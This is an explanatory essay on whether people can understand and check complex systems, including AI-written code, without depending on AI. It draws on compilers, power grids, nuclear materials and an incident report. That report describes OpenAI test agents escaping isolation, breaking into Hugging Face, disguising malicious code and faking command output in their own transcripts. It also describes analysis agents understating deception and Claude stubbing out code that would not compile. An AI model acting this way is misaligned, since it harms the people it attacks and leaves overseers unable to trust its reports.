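Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which a computer can run. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so building it requires an earlier C compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example of how an executable can contain information that is missing from its source. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The programmer must write the number 11 into the compiler's source once and build the compiler. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v" without the number, because the executable already contains it.

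Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, then used the same trick to hide a flaw. He altered a compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a C compiler. Once he had built this compiler, he could delete both alterations from its source. Each new compiler built from the clean source would still contain them, and would still add his password to the login program. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects anyone from untrusted code.

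Rebuilding the compiler and comparing the result with the original does not reveal the corruption, since a corrupted compiler reproduces itself. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a check that uses an unrelated second compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly built from its own source, the check has three steps.

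1. Compile the suspect's source with the unrelated compiler. The result is an intermediate compiler, whose bytes will differ from the suspect's because the two compilers translate differently.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is sound, it and the intermediate compiler are both faithful translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and the files in step 3 will match. A hidden flaw like Thompson's would make the files differ, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same flaw. The unrelated compiler can be slow and have other bugs, provided it translates this one source correctly.

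Wheeler formally proved that the check works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large C compiler widely used in industry. Several early attempts on GCC failed, and a colleague helped him find out why. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, which somebody still has to read and understand.

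A second remedy is to start from something so small that people can check it by hand. GNU Guix's *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%* calls software bootstrappable if it does not depend on an executable that nobody can build from source. Guix, a free system for building and installing software, once started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made executables, which its developers considered "next to impossible" to audit. Since 2023, as GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes, it has started from a program of 357 bytes. The program's source writes each byte as two characters with a comment, so a patient reader can verify all of it. This program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds another, and after several such stages the result is an ordinary C compiler.

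Even this chain relies on a separate ready-made program to drive the builds and on a processor that might have flaws of its own. Thompson thought a well-hidden flaw in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control equipment before they can generate their own. They normally take it from the grid. If the whole grid fails, the stations needed to restore it have no power to start.

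Grid operators get out of this circle with a few plants that can start without power from the grid. At a hydroelectric plant, for instance, a battery or a small diesel generator can provide enough power to open the gates and let water turn the turbines. The operators use that plant to energise a line to a larger one, which can then start its pumps. They reconnect customers in small blocks because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. They can check the balance on a meter, since the grid's frequency falls when demand is too high.

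Portugal restarted its grid this way after the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, using a hydroelectric plant and a gas plant. Spain also drew power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, so the electricity it needed for the restart did not have to come from its own grid.

### Three rough plates

Machinists check whether a part is flat by pressing it against a reference plate. Somebody had to make the first plate without a flat surface to compare it with. In 1840 the English engineer Joseph Whitworth publicised a method that needs only three rough plates. The machinist coats one with dye, rubs another against it, scrapes down the high spots the dye marks, and repeats this until the two touch all over. The machinist then does the same with the other pairs, over and over.

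Two plates would not be enough, because a shallow dome fits perfectly into a matching hollow. Suppose plate A has a dome 10 micrometres high, and the machinist has fitted B and C to it. Each of them now has a hollow 10 micrometres deep, so B laid on C leaves a gap of 20 micrometres in the middle. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three domes, with a hollow counting as negative. If every pair fits, then

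*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0.

The first two equations give *b* = *c*. The third then makes both of them zero, and *a* as well.

The method misses one kind of error. Three plates with the same slight twist, like a propeller blade's, also fit one another perfectly. Turning a plate face down doesn't change the direction of its twist, so the high corners of one plate meet the low corners of the other. Machinists detect the twist by rotating one plate a quarter turn and testing the fit again.

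### What got the engineers out

Guix and the grid operators each started from something small that they could trust, and Wheeler relied on a compiler with a separate history. Whitworth's method started from three bad plates, none of which could be trusted, and used a test that was much easier than the task. Seeing where two plates touch takes far less skill than making a flat one, and comparing two files is similarly easier than analysing a compiler. All of these engineers also had an exact target, such as identical bytes or a frequency of 50 hertz, and knew the procedure. Without that knowledge, grid operators could do little with a working hydroelectric plant because they would not know what to reconnect next.

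An AI model has no small seed of this kind. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, which a computer sets by training on text and other data. The nearest thing it has to source code is its training data, which is more than anyone could read. Even someone who read it all could not predict what the training would produce. The software that AI systems have written for the payment network is easier to check because it has source code, which engineers could read rule by rule and build with a compiler they trust.

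Tests that are easier than the task are more widely available. In 2023, for example, OpenAI researchers used the language model GPT-4 to explain neurons, the simple units that make up a neural network, in the much smaller model GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what seemed to activate each neuron, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The researchers scored each description by how well the prediction matched the measured activity. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 produced both the descriptions and the predictions, but it could not influence the measurements.

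Researchers can also test an explanation of a model by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the explanation predicts the effect. In 2024 a team at Anthropic strengthened a pattern of activity in its model Claude that the team had linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But an explanation of one pattern may pass this test and still omit another pattern that matters more.

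Computer-checked proofs, such as those in Lean, come closest to the engineering cases, because the checking program can itself be a small seed. The trusted core of one proof system, HOL Light, is only about 400 lines long, so people can read it. For the payment network, engineers could state in a line or two that no transfer may create or destroy money, and require a proof. Stating formally which refusals are fair to customers in a poor region would be much harder.

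### Reading tens of thousands of agents' messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face and an independent team both used AI to work out what the very large number of agents involved had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the sequence in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It did not yet know which model had attacked it, so it could not be sure that GLM-5.2 was independent of the attacker.

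The company did have ways to check the result. According to its technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces in part, it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs and compared them with its own platform's records. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as calling it "impractical" to do this by hand.

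The two companies also identified the same events from separate records, a check that neither had planned. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and that it had come across the same outside account.

The independent team had a harder job. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits, and relied mainly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This tool was less independent, because the same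 model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. OpenAI had locked away the research model that powered the rest.

The team could check some of the results easily. Early on, when it had only about 285 transcripts, it drew a random sample of 100 messages and had the analysis agents look for the author of each. Of the 15 messages about the attack, the agents could trace only three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. The transcripts evidently left out most of the activity, and OpenAI later supplied a much larger set. With that set, the agents found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and a probable author for six more. The team also estimated when each action took place and compared 20 of its estimates with the true times from OpenAI. The estimates were off by seconds or a few minutes, although in a separate test the worst was off by about nine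 hours.

Other mistakes took longer to find. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to verify in the time they had. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied.

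In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the recorded output of their own commands, so some of the evidence was false. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes a command that should have paused before finishing but returned immediately with a made-up result. All the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments like this one, but skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

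The dependence on AI here came from a lack of time. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), they would contain about 2 billion words in total. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them, and 300 people would need about 11 weeks. Understanding them would take longer, because many messages made little sense without their context. But a government that badly needed an account produced without AI could have paid for one.

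### When the checkers share their faults

The investigation also suggests that a second copy of a model adds little as a check on the first. An agent in the incident had tried to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project under an innocuous description. The analysis agent that summarised the attempt did not make clear that it was deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, so both agents understated the problem.

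Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than people expect. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent. Modern AI models have more in common than those programmers did, since many learn from much of the same text and some from one another's output. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

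Suppose two AI systems each fail to spot a false explanation of a fraud rule one time in ten. If their failures are independent, a false explanation gets past both one time in a hundred. If one system misses 60 per cent of what the other misses, the figure rises to six in a hundred, and adding more such systems may not lower it much. A different kind of test helps more. For example, engineers can suspend the rule in one town, or compare the network's records with those the banks keep.

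### Closed, or only expensive

The circle is closed if every tool that could examine a system depends on that system or shares its important faults, and if people have no test of their own that would expose those faults. Neither condition is likely to hold for a whole payment network. People can read its code, try changes on a small scale, and count refused payments without AI. For most of what a government would want to know, breaking the circle is therefore difficult but possible.

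Some faults are much harder to expose. Thompson's compiler worked correctly on every program except two, so testing it on ordinary programs would never have revealed the flaw. If 3,000 random trials of the payment network turn up no fault, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that faults affect fewer than one payment in a thousand. But they learn almost nothing about how the network would behave in a bank run, because none of the trials took place during one. Simulating a bank run would help, but the engineers would first have to think of every condition that might matter. If a trained model produced the network's behaviour in a crisis, and other models misjudged that behaviour in the same way, premises 3 and 4 could both hold for it.

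Even when people could eventually understand a system without AI, they still need AI in practice if doing so would take longer than they can wait. Suppose the payment network has 10 million lines of code and an engineer can study 200 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 50,000 hours, or about two months for 150 engineers. They could do this without AI if the country could live on paper payments for three months, but not if it could manage for only two weeks. With an older AI model that they had already tested thoroughly, the engineers might need much less time, but they would then depend on that model. In either case, the AI systems would have to stop revising the code while people were reading it.

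## Understanding a system that keeps changing

The estimate that 150 engineers could read the payment network's code in about two months holds only if the code stays the same while they read it. But the AI systems in the example revise it every night, so after two months some of what the engineers had learned would be out of date. People can catch up with such a system only if they come to understand it faster than it changes, or if someone can stop the changes for a while.

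### Programs that outlive their programmers

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that good documents help engineers much less than people expect. In his view, the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and the code and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it, which is close to understanding as defined here.

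On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought a new team could not revive such a program from its documents alone and would do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

Two cases had impressed him. In one, a group of programmers had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the original programmers' advice. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation described at length and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers spotted these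 problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other people later took over the new compiler without the original programmers' guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

The other case was a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The manufacturer's fault-finders had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and guidance, yet they regularly faced problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

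Naur argues that documents fall short because they cannot fully convey three abilities of a programmer who has the theory of a program. She can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with. She can justify why each part is as it is, though every justification ultimately rests on her own judgement about which design rules apply. She can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so find a clean way to meet it. Naur held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

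Two cases, partly second-hand, cannot show that revival is impossible. In both, people who lacked the full theory still managed with help. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics describes first taking Naur to mean that a program's structure contains the theory, then being disappointed to find that Naur places it only in people's minds. If the structure does contain some of the theory, a new team could recover that part by studying the code closely. Barn and Clark accept much of Naur's view and call for new tools built around it.

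If the program is still running, a new team also has more than documents to learn from. The team can change one thing and see what happens, as engineers could do with a fraud rule in one town. I think this makes revival slow rather than impossible, as Naur thought it was, provided that the program stays the same long enough for the team to build on the results.

Computers now recognise faces although nobody has written down rules for doing so, which weakens Naur's argument that only people can hold a program's theory. An AI system might hold something like such a theory, but it cannot pass on reasons it never had. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI coding agents. One said that developers pass on some design reasons only by word of mouth. He can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does,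 but the AI model cannot.

### Two speeds

At 200 lines an hour and 40 hours a week, the 150 engineers together read 1.2 million lines a week, out of 10 million. Suppose that the AI systems rewrite *c* lines a week, spread evenly over the code. Some of the rewriting then falls on lines that the engineers have already understood. If they understand *U* lines, their understanding grows each week by

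1.2 million − *c* × *U* / 10 million.

It stops growing when the two terms are equal, or when they have understood everything.

| Lines rewritten each week | What the engineers achieve |
|---|---|
| none | the whole code after about 8 weeks |
| 600,000 | the whole code after about 12 weeks |
| 1 million | the whole code after about 18 weeks |
| 2.4 million | never more than half of it |
| 12 million | never more than a tenth of it |

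If the AI systems rewrite more than 1.2 million lines a week, the share of the code the engineers can understand is their reading speed divided by the rewriting speed. At 600,000 lines a week, the engineers could catch up, but 75 of the 150 would have to keep reading for as long as the AI systems kept rewriting.

Lines of code are a crude measure of change, since changing a single fraud limit can matter more than reformatting a million lines. Real changes also tend to cluster in a few parts of a program, so engineers still understand the rest. But the changes can slow readers down by making the code harder to read. According to Lyu and colleagues, coding agents often add new logic on top of old instead of reorganising it. One interviewee found the same 1,000 lines in two places, so readers had to understand both versions.

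### How well people know code that AI wrote

People learn a good deal about code by writing it themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much of this understanding they lose when AI helps. Each of the 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. They then took a surprise test in which they looked for errors the researchers had planted in the code for all three tasks, including a ready-made solution to the third.

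Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written alone, 80 per cent in code they had written with AI, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. After adjustment for experience and other differences, finding one error took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds respectively. So people who worked with the assistant still learned much of what they would have learned alone. They finished programming about ten minutes sooner on average and spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. Oertel and colleagues call the debt in their experiment small and promptly repaid.

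The tasks were tiny, though, and the test came soon afterwards. Those who copied most from the assistant and from the task description took longer to find errors. The engineers in the payment example would be worse off still, since nearly all of the code would be new to them.

Lyu and colleagues use the term comprehension debt for working code that developers accept before they can explain, change and maintain it safely. The debt is harder to clear when there is more code. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. In another organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. Reading that much at 200 lines an hour would take more than 400 people working full time. These are the interviewees' own figures, and most interviewees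 work for large technology companies, which probably meet the problem early.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by the end of the study period it was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

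The share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise, which is reassuring about quality. But code can work well without anyone being able to explain it, so this doesn't show that anyone understood the changes. The company may have had enough people to read the new code. Its code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in roughly two years, and at 200 lines an hour, about three people reading full time could have kept up with that growth. Rewritten code would add to the work, perhaps a lot. Still, the official target counted completed changes, so engineers had little reason to spend time reading.

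The effects of a team falling behind are less well documented. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. One source also compares two speeds, "output velocity and comprehension velocity", and describes a ten-minute repair that becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Another warns of a state in which no human could understand a system in any reasonable time, which is very close to the threshold claim.

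None of these 76 accounts is a measurement, and they are not independent, because many respond to the same blog post by Storey. She saw a small case herself in a course she taught. By the eighth week, one student team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things and nobody could explain the earlier design decisions, though the students had blamed messy code.

### Eleven days of rewriting

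The fastest well-described example of AI outpacing human readers is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner thought a small team would have needed a full year to translate them. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude, working at once under his supervision, took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is the company's own account.

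A careful reader might manage 200 to 400 lines an hour, though this range is an assumption and actual speed depends on the code and the reader. At that pace, one person would need about 1,340 to 2,680 hours, or 33 to 67 working weeks, to read the original code once. Finishing within the 11 days would have required 15 to 30 people reading eight hours every day. The translation added more than a million lines, which would roughly double these figures. At its peak, the AI wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, as fast as 195 to 390 people could read.

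Nobody did that reading. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. The main safeguard that did not depend on Claude's judgement was Bun's own test suite, which makes about a million checks and works whichever language Bun is written in. Sumner read the planning documents, watched the output for problems, and changed the instructions when he found any, such as when Claude was putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile.

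The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and Sumner says none of that draft worked. The whole test suite passed after several more days of repairs. By July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

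The team probably lost less understanding in the translation than one would expect from the number of lines. Sumner asked for code that followed the original closely and kept its architecture, partly so that the team could still maintain it. Someone who knew how the Zig version handled network connections would know roughly where to look in the Rust version. In Naur's terms, most of the theory survived the change in the text. The translation also happened only once. Five people could read code the size of the original in 7 to 13 weeks if it stayed the same, but they couldn't keep up if AI systems redesigned it every month.

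### Freezing the system

If people freeze a system, even those who study it slowly will eventually catch up. Fast change can therefore make a loss of understanding permanent only if nobody can keep the system frozen for long enough.

Most of the harm from a freeze falls on users. Sumner ruled out a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features, because people who relied on Bun would have gained nothing from the wait. If the payment network were frozen for two months, criminals would have that long to learn how to get around its fraud rules. Engineers could reduce the harm by freezing one part at a time. Some financial markets froze by themselves in 2008, but a government that wants to study its payment network would have to choose when to freeze it and would be blamed for the harm.

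Stopping changes to the code may not be enough to freeze a system's behavior. Lyu and colleagues describe a problem they call "change nothing, change everything", in which an AI supplier updates its model and a system built on it behaves differently, even though the team has not changed its own code. Freezing the system therefore requires either a copy of the model or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the old version available, for which it would presumably charge the government.

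Engineers could instead study a copy of the network while the live version kept changing, so users would lose nothing. But afterwards the engineers would have to read everything that had changed in the meantime, and they would catch up only if they read faster than the AI systems wrote.

### Slowing the changes

A limit on how fast a system changes can stay in place indefinitely. Tavantzis and colleagues found that some practitioners recommend keeping changes small enough for a person to review. One has a rule never to generate more code than he can review in a sitting. Based on the figures above, a limit of 600,000 lines a week would let the payment engineers catch up in about 12 weeks.

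The firm has to pay the readers' salaries, it improves its system more slowly, and its customers wait longer for better services. A firm that accepts such a limit alone may lose business to rivals that don't, so a regulator would probably have to impose the same limit on every bank. The regulator would also have to exempt urgent security repairs, and firms would be tempted to call ordinary changes urgent.

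### Explanations that people have tested

Some practitioners in a study by Tavantzis and colleagues propose "comprehension gates", which bar any change to a program until a person can explain it. One suggestion is a coding agent that quizzes developers and blocks the change until they answer well. These gates slow changes and help people understand the ones that get through.

Reviewers have to do the extra work unless the rule assigns it to whoever asked for the change. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues complained that people who generate code leave the checking to colleagues later in the process. Overloaded reviewers may also approve changes without understanding them, as the silent approvals recorded by He and colleagues suggest. People's own sense of how well they understand the code is only a partial safeguard. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants' ratings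 of their own understanding tracked their performance, but 18 of 33 rated their understanding the same for code they wrote alone and code they wrote with AI.

A gate is more reliable if it requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. Before a new fraud rule goes live, for example, an engineer could predict how many payments it will refuse in one town. The network would apply the rule only there, and the engineer would compare the result with the prediction. This might take several days, which is practical for rules that decide who can pay but not for thousands of small repairs. Gates also don't cover code that is already running. And someone who can explain each of a hundred changes may still not understand how they interact.

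### Understanding only the limits

People could also let the code change freely and understand only what should stay constant. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two meetings of researchers and practitioners in Singapore and New York. Participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny, which makes human review unreliable. They expected trust in code to depend mainly on specifications that a computer can check, much as Bun's tests checked the translated code.

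One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues would go further and keep only the specifications, tests and tools, then have AI write the program again whenever necessary. In their survey of 80 people who build coding agents, 67.1 per cent rated this approach effective, while 53.9 per cent said the same of handing poorly understood code back to AI to maintain.

If the payment network's specification ran to 20,000 lines, one engineer could read it in 100 hours, far less time than reading the code would take. The specification would change only when the law or the banks' needs changed. But the engineer would understand the limits on the network without understanding how it works. She could see that it had broken a rule but might be unable to explain why, or to make it do something the rules did not cover. Roychoudhury and colleagues also warn that specifications inferred by AI from a program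 can stop matching it as the program changes.

Someone must also know what to write in the specification, and that takes the knowledge of how a program relates to the world, which Naur thought documents could not convey. If nobody thought to limit how many payments the network may refuse in any one region, every check could pass while shops in the poor region lost their customers. Users who wait for repairs during a freeze can see why they are waiting, but the shopkeepers would know only that payments were failing. The engineers would have no reason, based on the specification, to look for a fault.

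## Techniques that were lost and made again

Naur doubted that anyone could revive a program from its documents once the team that understood it had gone. People have several times had to remake something after those who knew how had retired or died, and these cases test his view more broadly. How they did it and what they still had to work with help show whether people could also regain a lost understanding of a payment network.

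### A warhead material with a useful impurity

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee produced it until about 1990, and the government then dismantled the production plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make more so it could refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. A pilot plant for small test batches had survived.

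The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late. The agency moved the pilot plant's funding to other programmes in 2003 and restored some of it a year later. It also shelved the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. It had warned in a report on an earlier refurbishment that this assumption is often wrong.

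In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches. An emergency effort to fix them missed the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to reviving the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby, including keeping its technicians in practice.

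Los Alamos National Laboratory published the explanation in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. According to the summary in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant made a purer product than the old one. The old purification method had left behind an impurity that the warhead design needed. The original makers had never tested for it or controlled it because they didn't know that it mattered. Once the new team understood its role, they changed the process to put it back.

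In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe" and had only met the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the work harder. GAO wrote that the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The impurity partly reconciles the two accounts. The agency may well have had the recipe, but following it exactly would still have failed in the new plant, because the recipe depended on a flaw in the old plant that nobody had written down. The retired staff might not have been able to explain the problem either, though they could have described how they used to clean the material.

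Sources also disagree about how much the lost knowledge mattered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found bad management and no lack of expertise. GAO did conclude that the programme's one-year delay almost exactly matched the delay in opening the plant. But the agency running the programme had set aside two years because it had to relearn the process, so bad management left it too little time to fill a real gap in knowledge. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which drew attention to the Los Alamos article, concluded that the recovery had needed only some emphasis. The group was arguing against people who had used the Fogbank delay to argue for a new generation of warheads. The dates give its conclusion some support, since the whole recovery took eight years but only about a year passed between the discovery of the bad batches and successful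 production in the spring of 2008.

Nobody recovered the technique for making a second material, used in the B61 bomb. The NNSA no longer made it and tried to develop an alternative, but could not produce one that met the requirements. GAO reports that the agency met its schedule only because the military relaxed a requirement and cut the number of bombs, and because workers could reuse the original material from bombs being dismantled. The requirement dated from the 1960s, and the agency had been testing the bomb under conditions the military no longer used. The supply of original material is limited by the number of old bombs left to dismantle.

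### Submarines after a gap in design

British engineers had designed nuclear submarines since the 1950s, but after the Vanguard class in the 1980s they had no new submarine to design for about a decade. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness shed most of its workforce after the Cold War. In 1997 the government ordered three submarines of a new class, Astute. It had also cut its own technical staff and passed much of the design responsibility to the contractor, which later became part of BAE Systems.

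The programme soon ran into trouble. Designers were using three-dimensional computer models for a whole submarine for the first time, and too few of them had seen a submarine through from first drawings to sea. In 2003 the government renegotiated the contract and brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, whose experienced designers and managers helped finish the detailed design and reorganise the work. BAE Systems launched the first boat in 2007. By 2009 the programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget. The navy commissioned the boat in 2010. A RAND study by Schank and colleagues (2011) treated the gap in design work as a major cause of these problems, along with the government's withdrawal from the details and overconfidence about the new software.

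Britain still had earlier submarines at sea and the drawings for them, but it lacked people who had recently designed one and knew in what order to settle thousands of connected decisions. Electric Boat could supply them because American yards had kept designing submarines and the two countries had shared nuclear submarine technology since 1958. The launch came about four years after the Americans arrived, which was quick by historical standards. A country without a close ally that also designed submarines could not have got this help, and some governments now pay to keep design teams together between projects.

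### Old concrete and new cement

Roman builders made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of rock. The dome of the Pantheon in Rome, finished in the 120s, is about 43 metres across and is still the world's largest unreinforced concrete dome. Builders in western Europe stopped working in concrete on this scale after the western empire fell, though they never stopped making lime mortar. Evidence of the technique is unusually good because hundreds of structures survived, as did a book by the Roman architect Vitruvius that gives proportions for the mix, including two parts of ash to one of lime for underwater work.

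Modern cement owes something to these remains, but engineers developed it without knowing why Roman concrete lasted so well. When the English engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar that would set under water for the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, he tested limes from different quarries and found that the best came from limestone containing clay. He mixed his with volcanic ash shipped from Italy. Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement, the ancestor of most modern cement, in 1824. Builders could by then make good concrete, and in 1913 architects in Breslau roofed a hall with a reinforced concrete dome some 65 metres across, though nobody had yet explained why the Roman material lasted.

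Part of the answer came in 2023, when Seymour and colleagues published a study of concrete from the walls of Privernum, an ancient town south of Rome. Roman concrete contains small white lumps of lime, which many researchers had blamed on careless mixing. Seymour and colleagues argued that the lumps formed because builders mixed in quicklime, a highly reactive form of lime. When water enters a crack, it dissolves calcium from the lumps, which then forms new crystals that fill the crack. They tested this by making concrete with quicklime, cracking it, and running water through the cracks. The cracks sealed within two weeks, while those in a similar concrete without quicklime did not.

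A two-week laboratory test cannot show what happens over two thousand years. The lack of steel that could rust also helps explain why the old buildings stand, and we see only the ones that did not fall down. The written record was another difficulty, since Vitruvius describes builders soaking the lime in water before mixing it, which would have used up the heat. In 2025 a team including some of the same researchers reported on a house in Pompeii that builders were repairing when Vesuvius erupted in 79. Piles of dry quicklime already mixed with ash at the site suggest that builders did not always follow the method Vitruvius described.

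After more than a thousand years, people regained the ability to build in concrete by finding a substitute, and they began to explain the original some two centuries later. A society that needs harbours and bridges can manage with the substitute in the meantime. This suggests that a country that had forgotten how to run its payment network could replace it long before anyone could explain how the old one had worked.

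### A cure that a wrong theory hid

In 1747 James Lind, a Royal Navy surgeon, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered far better than the rest. The navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795, and within a few years scurvy had almost disappeared from its ships.

The cure then failed even though the navy kept issuing juice. In the 1860s it replaced lemons from the Mediterranean with limes from the British West Indies. Many doctors believed that acid prevented scurvy, and limes are more acidic than lemons. Vitamin C is what actually prevents scurvy. Lime juice has much less of it than lemon juice, and bottling and storage destroy much of that. The change did no visible harm at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and few sailors went without fresh food long enough to fall ill. When men on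 a British Arctic expedition in 1875 and 1876 developed scurvy after drinking lime juice all winter, some doctors concluded that the juice had never been the cure.

By the end of the nineteenth century, many experts blamed scurvy on poisons produced by bacteria in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, from 1901 to 1904, took care over the quality of its tinned food but had an outbreak anyway. Lind's book was still in libraries and lemons were on sale in any large town, but people had lost the ability to tell which part of the old practice worked.

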